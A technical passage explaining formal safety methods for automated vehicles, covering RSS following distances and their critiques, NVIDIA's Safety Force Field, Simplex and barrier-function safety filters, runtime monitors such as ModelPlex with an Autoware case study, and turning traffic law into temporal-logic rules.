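1. While responding, the follower covers *vδ* + ½*aδ*² and reaches the speed *v* + *aδ*.
2. It then needs (*v* + *aδ*)²/(2*b*) to stop.
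3. The leader covers *w*²/(2*c*) before it stops.

The gap has to make up the difference:

*d* = *vδ* + ½*aδ*² + (*v* + *aδ*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*c*),

or zero if the result is negative. With *a* = 0, this is the distance that Pek and Althoff require at the end of a fail-safe trajectory that finishes behind a moving car.

Let both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 1 s, acceleration of 3 m/s², follower braking of at least 4 m/s² and leader braking of at most 8 m/s². The distance is 20 + 1.5 + 66.1 − 25 = 62.6 m, or about three seconds of driving. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

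| Change | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 62.6 m |
| Follower brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 40.6 m |
| Response time is 0.5 s | 43.2 m |
| Follower does not accelerate while responding | 45.0 m |
| Leader can brake at 10 m/s² | 67.6 m |
| Leader can stop instantly | 87.6 m |

In this example, the assumptions about the follower affect the required gap more than a moderate change in the leader's braking does. The follower must also meet these assumptions, so a vehicle that relies on the 40.6 m gap must brake at 6 m/s² when the gap becomes too short.

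Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to the theory, takes *b* to be the hardest braking that is still comfortable, which engineers can choose. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, instead take it to be the least braking that the vehicle is capable of, which depends on its brakes, its tyres and the road. The comfortable value is lower than the vehicle's capability on dry asphalt, but on ice the vehicle may not be able to brake that hard.

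The formula compares only the two vehicles' stopping points. That is enough if the leader can brake harder than the follower, because the gap is then smallest either at the start or when both vehicles have stopped. Koopman and colleagues found that the formula can miss a collision when the follower has the better brakes. Suppose a car doing 30 m/s comes up behind a lorry doing 20 m/s. The lorry brakes at 4 m/s², and the car holds its speed for 0.5 s before braking at 8 m/s². The formula gives a minimum gap of 21.3 m, but avoiding a collision takes 23.5 m. With a gap of 21.3 m, the car hits the lorry at a closing speed of about 4 m/s while both are still moving, although its calculated stopping point is behind the lorry's. Koopman and colleagues therefore add a second formula for such cases and use the larger result.

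### Sideways distance and the proper response

For cars side by side, RSS assumes that both may accelerate towards each other during the response time and that both then brake sideways. If *u* is a car's sideways speed towards the other, *p* its greatest sideways acceleration and *q* its least sideways braking, it moves

*uδ* + ½*pδ*² + (*u* + *pδ*)²/(2*q*)

towards the other car. The safe lateral distance is the sum for both cars plus a small allowance for weaving within the lane. With a response time of 0.5 s, 1 m/s² for both *p* and *q*, and an allowance of 0.1 m, two cars driving straight need 0.6 m. If one of them is drifting across at 0.5 m/s, they need 1.2 m.

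RSS accepts the 1.5 m gap that a verifier with purely physical limits would reject, because it assumes that vehicles move much more gently than those limits allow and that the other driver will correct course.

A situation is dangerous only when the longitudinal and lateral distances are both too short. The *proper response* depends on which distance was still safe just before the situation became dangerous. If the cars were one behind the other, the follower must brake at *b* or harder after the response time, and the leader must not brake harder than *c*. If they were side by side, both must stop moving towards each other. A driver who starts to cut in too close therefore has to break off, while the driver alongside only has to avoid steering towards the first car.

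At junctions, the vehicle without priority must be able to stop before it enters the other vehicle's path. A vehicle with a green light must still brake for a car that ran a red light and is stuck in the junction, if it has enough distance to do so.

The safety proof is an induction, like the one for fail-safe trajectories. Two cars start in a safe situation. When the situation becomes dangerous, their proper responses keep them apart until it is safe again or they have stopped closing on each other, and the argument then repeats. Each car can treat every neighbour separately and obey the strictest resulting limit, because the responses never conflict. If the rules also required a lead car to accelerate when another car approached fast from behind, a car might have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

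Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that no collision occurs if every road user responds properly. For a single vehicle in ordinary traffic, the proof shows only that it will not run into the car ahead as long as that car does not reverse or brake harder than *c*. If *c* is 8 m/s² and the follower keeps a gap of 62.6 m, but the leader brakes at 10 m/s², the follower hits it at 6.3 m/s (23 km/h) in the worst case.

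### The formula as an accept-or-reject test

One way to use RSS is to monitor the present state and take over when the distance is about to become unsafe. Hasuo describes this with the *simplex architecture*, in which a decision module switches from a complex controller to a simple one that carries out the proper response. The module switches back if the safety condition holds again.

In a planner with behaviour components, the verifier can act earlier by checking the state a proposed trajectory leads to. Suppose the ego vehicle is 64 m behind the leader, both are driving at 20 m/s, and the planner cannot change course for another 0.4 s.

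- A lane-following component proposes to hold the speed. The gap stays at 64 m and the vehicle needs 62.6 m, so the verifier accepts.
- Another component proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². After 0.4 s the vehicle would be doing 20.8 m/s with a gap of 63.8 m. It would need 68.1 m, so the verifier rejects.

This check assumes that the leader holds its speed for 0.4 s. If the leader brakes during that time, the distance may become unsafe before the next decision. The response time in the formula covers this delay, provided that detection, planning and the build-up of brake pressure take no more than 1 s in total.

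For a lane change, the verifier also checks the distance to the car behind in the target lane, treating the ego vehicle as the leader. In the earlier example, where the ego vehicle moves in at 15 m/s ahead of a car doing 25 m/s, the simple condition required 22.5 m. With the same reaction time and braking for the follower, RSS requires 110 m. The simple condition assumed that the ego vehicle would hold its speed, whereas RSS allows for it to brake at 8 m/s² as soon as it has changed lanes and for the follower to accelerate before braking.

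Hasuo proves that a trajectory is free of collisions if, at every moment, either the safety condition of some rule holds or the vehicle is carrying out a proper response that it began while that condition held. The proper response replaces a separately planned fail-safe trajectory. But each rule covers one kind of scenario, and nobody has a complete set. Where no rule applies, Hasuo leaves the complex controller in charge on a best-effort basis. The designer of an arbitration graph must explicitly decide what to do in this case, because a verifier must return a verdict even when no rule matches.

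### Never colliding and never being at fault

The two guarantees of RSS are easy to confuse. The first is that there will be no collisions if everybody complies, which no manufacturer can bring about alone. The second is that the automated vehicle will never be responsible for a collision. This is partly a matter of definition, since RSS calls a road user responsible if they did not respond properly. There is also a proof that, when all road users can see each other, at least one party to any collision must have broken the rules.

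Like Koschi and Althoff, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that absolute safety is impossible. A car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing if one of them steers into it, and the only way to avoid such situations is not to drive.

They also doubt that driving tests could establish the safety of a planner. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. To show a rate a thousand times lower, a developer would need to test for around a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and start again after each change to the planning software. An explicit rule avoids the need for this testing because engineers can check compliance in each situation. Hasuo adds that unclear liability discourages manufacturers, and that a record of compliance with RSS would be strong evidence that a vehicle acted responsibly.

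On this view, the parameters define what road users may expect of one another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these parameters. IEEE 2846, a later standard, covers such assumptions.

### Roads and brakes that vary

Koopman and colleagues accept the formula for common situations but question whether anyone can supply its inputs. A 10% downhill gradient reduces both cars' braking by about 1 m/s², which raises the 40.6 m in the table to 45.8 m. In a bend, the tyres use the same grip to steer and brake. If they can provide 8 m/s² in total and the bend uses 5 m/s², about 6.2 m/s² remains for braking. Worn or overheated brakes reduce braking further, and a leader on a cleared track in the snow may stop much faster than a follower on the ice beside it.

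The calculated following distance for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a response time of 0.5 s ranges from 1.4 m, when the ego vehicle has excellent grip and the leader has very little, to 727 m, when the ego vehicle is on ice and the leader is not. A verifier with a single worst-case setting would require more than 700 m on a dry summer day.

Their remedy is to divide the operational design domain, the conditions for which the system is designed, into many small *micro-ODDs*. Each has narrow limits on braking, within which RSS can prove a distance safe. The vehicle then has to recognise which micro-ODD it is in, which it can do only with some probability. It can use indirect evidence, for instance by slowing before a bridge when the temperature is near freezing. Intel, which owned Mobileye, funded the work and employed one of its three authors, so the work is both a criticism from within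 the project and a defence of it.

Micro-ODDs make the proofs usable in ordinary weather, but a wrong classification can leave a vehicle following too closely. In the same calculations, an ego vehicle that assumes it can brake at 0.6 g or more keeps 40.5 m behind a leader braking at up to 1 g. If the road allows the ego vehicle only 0.3 g, it needs 100.1 m.

### Perfect perception

The formulas assume that measured positions and speeds are correct. If the leader in the opening example is travelling at 18 m/s instead of the measured 20 m/s, the required distance is 67.4 m, but the verifier still accepts 62.6 m. Like set-based verification, RSS gives no protection against hitting a road user whom the sensors miss.

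Even a small measurement error can matter if it changes which rule applies. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a stationary vehicle 150 m ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s. A position error of 5 m, less than 3.5% of the distance, can place the stationary vehicle on the roadside when it is actually in the car's lane and requires immediate braking at 3 m/s². They therefore want developers to measure sensor accuracy relative to the lanes as well as to the car.

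They separate sensing from planning and answer the wider objection with redundancy, so that at least two independent subsystems can detect every object. If the subsystems fail independently, the chance that all fail together is the product of their individual chances, so each needs far less testing than the whole system. They estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving could then support a target of one fatality per billion hours. The estimate depends on independence, which is violated when, for example, fog impairs both a camera and a laser scanner. Developers would have to show from data how often such shared failures occur. Hasuo lists errors in perception among the open problems of RSS.

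### Blame and harm

A vehicle can satisfy a standard of responsibility and still hurt people it might have avoided hurting. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss a pedestrian waiting at a red light while a vehicle approaches on green. Under their standard, the vehicle may drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the vehicle is closer than the safe distance, the vehicle is not responsible for hitting him.

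At 50 km/h, with the parameters of the opening example, the safe distance to a person standing in the road is 51 m. A vehicle that reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 19 m. If a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead, the vehicle can therefore prevent an accident for which it would not be at fault under the distance rule.

The fifth rule of RSS already addresses this objection. If another road user fails to respond properly, the vehicle must take evasive action whenever a manoeuvre exists that avoids the collision without breaching its duties to others. Under this rule, the vehicle must brake at 30 m.

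At 15 m the vehicle cannot stop in time, and the duty to evade covers only manoeuvres that prevent the collision. The vehicle hits the pedestrian at 29 km/h if it brakes at 8 m/s² and at 41 km/h if it brakes at 4 m/s², but RSS does not distinguish between these outcomes. The proof gives developers no reason to add a rule to brake as hard as possible, although they can do so. Because RSS sets a minimum for braking, such a rule is compatible with it up to the limit *c*.

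Assumptions about other road users also affect how fast a vehicle may travel before an emergency. RSS permits a vehicle to assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car will not step out in front of it, which keeps traffic from crawling past every parked car. Koschi and Althoff instead place a phantom pedestrian behind the parked car if people may cross there. Koopman and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which the vehicle slows sharply if a ball rolls into the street, because a child often follows.

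Responsibility for a collision can be unclear under RSS, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede. For example, an ego vehicle may be following a car at a safe distance when the car swerves at the last moment to reveal a stationary vehicle. RSS allows the ego vehicle to assume that the car ahead is keeping its own safe distance, so if the ego vehicle cannot swerve too, it may hit the stationary vehicle without having broken a rule. The driver who swerved did break a rule but was not in the collision. Their no-collision result covers this case only because it assumes that the swerving driver would have complied as well.

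*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as a social one. The values of *b* and *c* therefore depend partly on how much risk a society accepts to keep traffic moving, and a proof cannot determine them.

### Rules that also reach a goal

A vehicle with a fault may need to reach the hard shoulder, and a rule that only makes it brake can leave it stopped in a live lane. *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (Hasuo et al., 2022) extends RSS to cases where the vehicle must reach a particular place as well as avoid the car ahead.

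They adapt Floyd–Hoare logic, which computer scientists use to prove programs correct. A statement in their version has the form

{*A*} *α* {*B*} : *S*.

It means that if condition *A* holds at the start, carrying out the control strategy *α* ends with *B* true, and *S* holds throughout. For driving, *S* is the absence of collisions and *B* is the goal. If one strategy leads from *A* to *B* and another from *B* to *C*, carrying them out in sequence leads from *A* to *C*.

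*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) explains the method with a vehicle that has to cross a lane and stop at a given point on the shoulder. The proof works backwards from that point. To illustrate with round numbers, a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 3 m/s² needs 37.5 m to stop, so it must be on the shoulder at least that far before the stopping point. Two lane changes of 4 s each add 120 m. The vehicle must therefore begin at least 157.5 m before the stopping point and find safe gaps on the way. If it is closer, the rule does not apply and the planner needs another target.

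Hasuo and colleagues report that in their experiments the rules both prevented collisions and achieved the goal. The method offers a better-planned ending than the emergency stop in the lowest fallback layer. But it needs more road and knowledge of the surrounding traffic, so it cannot replace that stop when the environment model has failed.

Other work has extended the proofs to more situations or made them more rigorous. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) applies the logic to junctions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to show that no collisions occur under the longitudinal rule.

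### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

Safety Force Field, from the chip maker NVIDIA, is a related condition. Every road user has a *safety procedure*, such as driving straight on and braking. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* defines a minimum of braking for this procedure and a second schedule for the hardest braking physically possible. The points in space and time between these two extremes form the road user's *claimed set*. Two road users are in conflict when they claim the same place at the same time.

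For two cars in one lane, the check in Nvidia's Safety Force Field resembles the RSS comparison between a follower that brakes only as much as it must and a leader that brakes as hard as it can. For other road layouts, the software compares volumes in space and time instead of using separate longitudinal and lateral formulas. According to VentureBeat's *Nvidia's Safety Force Field is mathematically designed to prevent autonomous vehicle crashes*, the method accounts for both braking and steering and relies on the single principle of avoiding collisions.

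NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Sample*, a page of software documentation, describes a test of whether a chosen steering angle and acceleration are safe if all road users carry out their safety procedures. The guarantee depends on cooperation, as in RSS. Unlike the verifier in an arbitration graph, the software also replaces an unsafe control with a safe one. This avoids a search through other options, but the part that corrects the control needs as much scrutiny as the part that checks it.

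In *Innovation Requires Originality*, Mobileye accused NVIDIA of imitating RSS in its own safety model. The assumptions the two models share matter more for safety than which came first, because a driver who ignores their safety procedure undermines both proofs.

### Responsibility in work from 2026

*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the vehicle. If the network connection adds 0.2 s to the response time in the opening example, the safe distance given by the formula rises from 62.6 m to 70.8 m.

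*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses RSS to examine fault in artificially generated conflicts. The method keeps the adversarial car's path fixed and replaces the response of the vehicle under test with that of a reference model. RSS is an auxiliary reference, and the main model brakes gradually harder as danger increases, which the paper considers closer to how drivers brake than a switch between safe and unsafe. Using several references shows whether a verdict on fault depends on the choice of model.

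*Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) drops fixed duties. It defines responsibility as the share that each road user contributes to keeping a common safety limit, learns a probability distribution over these shares from recorded human driving, and passes it to a safety filter. This could reduce needless braking where people routinely make room for one another. But the learned shares reflect how people actually drive, and some drivers leave too much to others. A learned distribution is also harder for a regulator to inspect and change than a braking limit of 8 m/s².

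## Proofs carried over to running software and to traffic rules

The fail-safe and RSS proofs apply to equations of motion. They carry over to a vehicle only if its software, which is a large program, and the road, whose grip varies, behave as the equations assume. Traffic law raises a similar problem, because somebody has to turn its wording into conditions that a program can test.

### The Simplex architecture

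The decision module that Hasuo uses to switch between a complex and a simple controller comes from industrial control. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe factories that kept outdated control software because a faulty upgrade could stop production. Running three copies and following the majority did not help, because two old copies would outvote a single upgraded one, and a bug shared by two upgraded copies would bring the system down. The Simplex architecture lets the new controller run the machine while a trusted one is ready to take over. At demonstrations, audience members put their own bugs into software that balanced an upright pendulum and, according to their report, could not make the control worse.

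Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with sorting. A program can quickly check whether a list is in order, so it can use a fast, unverified sorting routine and fall back on a slow, proven one if the check fails. A control command may have no such test of correctness. Simplex therefore checks the state the command would lead to, rejects any command that might cause instability and accepts all others, good or bad. In Sha's practical example, the Boeing 777, the normal flight-control software should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, based on the older 747, can stabilise.

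Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, state the switching condition precisely. A state is *recoverable* if the trusted controller, taking over from there, keeps the system safe for ever. Every Δ*t* seconds, the decision module computes which states the system can reach under the current command. The untrusted controller stays in charge only if

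- no state reachable within Δ*t* is unsafe, and
- every state reachable at the end of Δ*t* is recoverable.

If the test fails, the trusted controller takes over at once. It can do so because the present state passed the same test one period earlier. Fail-safe trajectories rely on the same induction, but with a stored trajectory instead of a proven controller.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, 26 m before a stop line, and the trusted controller brakes at 5 m/s². The car needs 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 m to stop, so the state is recoverable. The decision period is 0.2 s. If the untrusted controller holds the speed, 23 m will remain at the next decision and the car will still need 22.5 m, so the untrusted controller may continue. If the untrusted controller would instead accelerate at 2 m/s², just under 23 m will remain but the car will need 23.7 m. In that case the trusted controller has to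 take over now, while the car can still stop 3.5 m short of the line.

### Finding the recoverable states

In this example, a one-line formula gives the recoverable states. Yang and colleagues credit the earliest method for more complicated systems to Seto and Sha. That method uses Lyapunov stability theory and works only for linear systems with a linear trusted controller. Later methods explore all reachable states, which quickly requires too much computation because the time horizon is unbounded.

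Yang and colleagues use a *barrier certificate* instead. This is a function *B* of the state that is positive in every unsafe state, zero or negative in every initial state, and never increases while the trusted controller is in charge. A system that starts with *B* ≤ 0 can therefore never reach an unsafe state. For the car at the stop line, with distance *r* remaining and braking *b*, a suitable function is

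*B* = *v*²/(2*b*) − *r*.

While the car brakes at *b*, its stopping distance and the remaining distance shrink at the same rate, so *B* stays constant.

Yang and colleagues computed certificates in 1.5 s for a slightly more complex stop-sign controller, which can also accelerate. Because the numerical solver sometimes returns wrong answers, they used a second program to check the result, which took 0.3 s. They could find a certificate only by treating the sign at position 11.3 as if it were 1.3 units closer. The proof is sound, but the car cannot use all the distance available to it. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) adds an automated method for deriving the switching rule from the certificate.

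The safety argument also requires that faults in the untrusted software cannot corrupt the trusted software, and that the trusted software always runs in time. Sha lists both requirements, and they apply equally to a verifier in a planner. In the 1995 design, each subsystem runs in its own memory, and the safety controller can have a higher priority on the processor. Even a proved safety condition gives no guarantee if a learned lane-change component overwrites the verifier's memory.

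In the arbitration graph, Spieker and colleagues let an emergency stop run without verification when everything else has failed. A Simplex system never leaves the states from which its last controller provably works, but this guarantee holds only for the modelled system. Yang and colleagues also assume reliable hardware and, in the car example, no disturbances.

### Altering a command instead of rejecting it

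A *control barrier function* allows a filter to change a command as little as necessary. It is a function *h* of the state that is zero or positive when the state is safe. Engineers normally give it the opposite sign to a barrier certificate. The filter accepts only commands for which

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*,

where *γ* is a positive constant. Far inside the safe set, *h* is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. It follows that *h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0)e^(−*γt*), so a state that starts safe stays safe. Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to the proposal.

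Take a two-second following distance as the safe set, so that *h* = *d* − 2*v*, where *d* is the gap and *v* the ego vehicle's speed. With the leader's speed *w* and the ego vehicle's acceleration *u*, the gap changes at *w* − *v* and the inequality becomes

*u* ≤ (*w* − *v* + *γh*)/2.

If the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, 45 m behind a leader travelling at 18 m/s, *h* is 5 m. With *γ* = 0.5 per second, the limit on *u* is 0.25 m/s². A proposed acceleration of 1 m/s² is reduced to 0.25 m/s², and a proposal to brake goes through unchanged.

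The guarantee fails if no available command satisfies the inequality. Suppose a vehicle doing 2 m/s appears 40 m ahead. Now *h* is zero and the filter requires braking at 9 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 8 m/s². The car could still avoid a collision, because at 8 m/s² it would close only about 20 m of the gap before slowing to the other vehicle's speed, but the proof no longer applies. A designer therefore has to choose *h* so that every safe state has an admissible command, which is as hard as finding the recoverable states in Simplex.

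*Predictive safety filters* replace the inequality with a short planning problem. They look for the command that is closest to the proposed one and still leaves a trajectory to a safe end state in the model. This resembles the test for a fail-safe trajectory, except that the filter changes a proposal that fails, whereas a verifier would discard it.

Yang and colleagues compare their switch with a barrier method by Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, which corrects one controller with minimal changes. They consider the barrier method less flexible because it depends entirely on that controller. In a planner with many components, rejecting trajectories instead of correcting them also ensures that the vehicle only drives trajectories that some component planned as a whole. A filter that halves the steering in a lane change may leave the car astride two lanes. But a small correction can save a good manoeuvre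 that a verifier would reject for exceeding a limit by a centimetre.

### Delaying, dropping and inserting commands

The enforcer in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) can also change the timing of commands. The paper expresses the safety condition as a *hybrid automaton*, a set of driving modes with an equation of motion for each and conditions for moving between them. The enforcer compares each command with this automaton and may drop it, delay it, or insert a command of its own between two from the controller.

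In the paper's example, a faulty cruise control issues one command a second, and the ego vehicle must stay more than 10 m behind a car travelling at 50 km/h. The automaton allows acceleration only when the gap exceeds 100 m. The ego vehicle starts 95 m back at 10 m/s, and the controller issues a command to accelerate after 1 s. The enforcer delays this command until 1.29 s, when the gap passes 100 m. At 5.22 s the gap falls below 100 m again, and the enforcer inserts a command to hold the speed. It discards another acceleration command at 9 s and starts to slow the vehicle at 10.67 s. After 15 s the gap is 55.6 m. Without the enforcer, the gap eventually falls below 10 m. Each command took 4.67 ms to process on average.

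The enforcer leaves commands that satisfy the condition unchanged. The method also tests whether a condition is enforceable, which requires every permitted state to have at least one action that leads to another permitted state. A control barrier function requires the same property.

This guarantee applies only when the leader holds its speed. The speed curve used to set the thresholds allows 14.7 m/s at a gap of 12 m. Suppose both cars are travelling at 13.9 m/s with that gap, and the leader brakes just after a measurement. The next measurement may come as much as a second later, and the ego vehicle would travel 13.9 m in that time without braking. If both cars brake equally hard, they collide. An enforcer for ordinary traffic would need to use the distances from the earlier proofs, which depend on assumptions about reaction time and braking.

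### Testing whether the vehicle still behaves like the model

All these methods rely on a model of how the vehicle moves. ModelPlex, by Mitsch and Platzer, derives a monitor from the proof that tests this model while the system runs. The proof uses *differential dynamic logic*, a language for systems in which a program makes decisions at intervals and physics acts in between. A statement about the car at the stop line has the form

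*r* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*) → [(control; motion)\*] *r* ≥ 0.

The asterisk stands for any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean that what follows holds after every possible run. The formula says that if the car can stop in time at the start, it never crosses the line, however often it repeats the cycle of control and motion. For this to be true, the control part may choose an acceleration *a* for the next *T* seconds only if

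*vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*) ≤ *r*,

and must otherwise brake at *b*. This is the Simplex test from the example above, written as a condition in the model.

On the real car, the monitor compares each command with the condition just given, and each new measurement with what the model could have produced from the previous one. Suppose the car starts braking at a speed of 15 m/s. With braking at 5 m/s², the model predicts 14 m/s after 0.2 s. On a wet road the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², and the measured speed is 14.4 m/s. The monitor raises an alarm if the model allows a measurement error of less than 0.4 m/s.

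A verifier that only inspects proposed trajectories would miss this mismatch. The monitor detects it, but only after the car has relied on the wrong value. At 14.4 m/s and with braking of 3 m/s², the car needs 34.6 m to stop, whereas the model predicts 19.6 m from 14 m/s. The alarm shows that the proof no longer applies and gives the planner a reason to use a lower braking value from then on, but the car still lacks the extra 15 m it needs to stop.

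### The Autoware study

Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, applied this approach by hand to Autoware, an open-source driving system used by researchers and companies. Earlier applications of ModelPlex to vehicles had used only simple simulators, not a complete driving system. The study covers the controller that turns a planned trajectory into steering and acceleration, but not the choice of manoeuvre or other road users.

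Autoware's control code was too complicated to prove directly. Ishii adapted an existing model of a ground robot that drives towards one waypoint at a time. The model allows any curvature and acceleration that satisfy certain constraints, so it covers many controllers, including, if the constraints hold, Autoware's. With the theorem prover KeYmaera X, he proved two properties:

- The vehicle stays within a margin *ε* of an arc to the waypoint, and if it comes within *ε* of the waypoint, its speed is within the target range.
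- From any state it can reach while moving towards a waypoint ahead, some sequence of commands takes it there at an acceptable speed.

The monitor then tested the constraints on recorded simulation runs. One group limits acceleration and requires enough remaining distance to reach the target speed. Another concerns steering. If the waypoint is *x* metres ahead and *y* metres to the side, the curvature *k* must satisfy |*k*|*ε* ≤ 1 and

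|*k*(*x*² + *y*² − *ε*²)/2 − *y*| < *ε*.

For a waypoint 10 m ahead and 1 m to the side, the exact arc has a radius of 50.5 m. If the controller steers along an arc with a 40 m radius instead, the left-hand side is 0.26 m. The command fails if the margin is set to 0.2 m and passes if it is set to 0.4 m.

Ishii ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo. He used a lightweight simulator with a simple vehicle model and AWSIM, which has a physics engine. He divided the recordings into windows, each running from a starting position to the first waypoint, and obtained between about 2,000 and 2,800 per simulator and setting. With a margin of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed, the results were as follows:

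| Outcome | Lightweight simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting condition not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Constraints met, waypoint reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Constraints met, waypoint missed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Constraints broken, waypoint reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Constraints broken, waypoint missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The main result is the zeros, which mean that the vehicle reached the waypoint whenever it had met the constraints, at every setting and in both simulators. The second property is only that suitable commands exist, so the recordings add to the proof by showing that Autoware found them.

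Ishii puts Autoware's accuracy at about 0.2 to 0.4 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed, because the constraints matched the actual outcomes best at these settings. The vehicle missed even the 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s target in 6% to 10% of windows, so these figures are not upper limits on the error. Such errors matter for a safety check further up in the planner, because a car doing 15.8 m/s instead of the intended 15 m/s needs another 2.5 m to stop at 5 m/s². Pek and Althoff's safety margin for imperfect tracking has to cover this extra distance.

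The monitor worked offline, after each run. Ishii considers it fast enough to run while driving, but leaves intervention in unsafe cases to future work. The percentages exclude tasks that produced no recordings, 7 in the lightweight simulator and 19 in AWSIM, which include some of the runs that went worst. Ishii could not determine the exact cause of the AWSIM failures.

### How a traffic rule becomes a formula

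A trajectory can avoid collisions and still be illegal. To check it against traffic law, a program needs a formula that the trajectory either satisfies or violates. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys attempts to write such formulas. Many use *temporal logic*, which adds words such as "always" and "within three seconds" to ordinary logic. Esterle and colleagues formalised German motorway rules this way, and Maierhofer and colleagues did the same for motorways and later for junctions.

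Consider the rule that a driver must keep a sufficient distance, and must restore it promptly if another car cuts in. An engineer might take "sufficient" to mean two seconds of driving and "promptly" to mean within three seconds. The second half of the rule then reads

G ( cut-in → F[0,3] ( *d* − 2*v* ≥ 0 ) ).

G means "at every moment of the trajectory" and F[0,3] means "at some moment in the next three seconds". So whenever a car cuts in, the gap in metres must, within three seconds, reach at least twice the ego vehicle's speed in metres per second.

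*Signal temporal logic* also gives a numerical margin. For the inequality, the margin at any moment is *d* − 2*v*. For "at some moment", the program takes the largest margin in the interval, and for "at every moment", it takes the smallest.

Suppose a car cuts in 36 m ahead of the ego vehicle, with both doing 20 m/s. A component proposes to brake at 1 m/s² for two seconds and then hold 18 m/s. If the other car keeps its speed, the values are:

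| Time after the cut-in | Gap | Required gap | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 36 m | 40 m | −4 m |
| 1 s | 36.5 m | 38 m | −1.5 m |
| 2 s | 38 m | 36 m | +2 m |
| 3 s | 40 m | 36 m | +4 m |

The largest value is +4 m, so the trajectory satisfies the rule and would still satisfy it if the gap were up to 4 m smaller throughout. A proposal to stay at 20 m/s has a margin of −4 m, so it fails.

The result depends on the forecast of the other car's movement. If that car brakes at 1.5 m/s² after cutting in, the margin for the same proposal never rises above −1 m, so the proposal never complies. To guarantee compliance, a verifier would have to compute the margin for every movement the other car might make, as set-based verification does for collisions. Margins for different rules also come in different units, so a program cannot compare 4 m of distance with 2 km/h below a speed limit unless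 somebody decides how to weight them.

Legal checks can also come earlier in the planner. Manas and colleagues describe a system by Han and colleagues that looks up the local rules and disables overtaking in a no-passing zone. In an arbitration graph, this check would be part of the invocation condition, so the trajectory would still need its own check.

### Proving the rule checker correct

The program that evaluates the formula may contain mistakes. Rizaldi and colleagues formalised several traffic rules in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL and used it to verify rules such as the safe distance. According to Ishii, they also generated the monitors from this formal version, which avoids the errors programmers make when translating a definition into code by hand.

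A theorem prover accepts a proof only if the proof covers every case in the definition. This matters for distance rules, where Koopman and colleagues found a case that the plain RSS formula misses. Manas and colleagues note that such proofs rule out only particular bad outcomes, under given assumptions, and only if the vehicle follows the formalised rules. A checker proven to test correctly for a two-second gap still applies the wrong legal standard if a court expects a longer gap.

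### Rules that conflict

Sometimes no trajectory obeys every rule. A *rulebook* handles this by ranking the rules. In a version by Xiao and colleagues, any two rules are either equally important or one outranks the other. The planner prefers the trajectory that does best on the most important rules and uses less important ones only to break ties.

For example, suppose a vehicle comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road with a solid centre line. Passing within its lane would leave only 0.8 m to the cyclist, while crossing the line by 0.7 m would leave 1.5 m. If the rule on distance to cyclists ranks above the rule on the centre line, the vehicle crosses the line to pass, provided the oncoming lane is free. If somebody adds a rule that forbids any crossing of the line and ranks it highest, the vehicle stays behind the cyclist.

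Planners that treat rules as penalties in a cost function may choose a serious violation if it brings enough small gains in time or comfort. Ranking the rules prevents this, but a ranking compares trajectories with one another, whereas a verifier checks each one separately. A designer could put the rules that must never be broken into the verifier and have the arbitrator use the rest to rank the options. That would also solve the ambulance problem, where a strict legal check in the verifier allows no exception.

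### Words that resist a formula

The word "sufficient" was the hardest part of the distance rule because the law does not define it with a number. In the example, staying at 20 m/s with a gap of 36 m fails a two-second rule by 4 m, just meets a 1.8-second rule and passes a 1.5-second rule with 6 m to spare, although the logic is the same each time. Other duties are even vaguer. The German road traffic code begins by requiring constant care and mutual consideration, and measuring gaps and speeds cannot settle whether a driver was considerate.

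McLachlan and colleagues try to make such choices visible. They turn the legal text first into structured English and then into logic, so that both lawyers and engineers can examine each step. Manas and colleagues argue that the thresholds added during formalisation must be legally defensible. They also note that encoding a whole traffic code is so laborious that researchers often start with a subset, such as motorway rules. A trajectory that satisfies every formula may therefore still break a rule that nobody has encoded.

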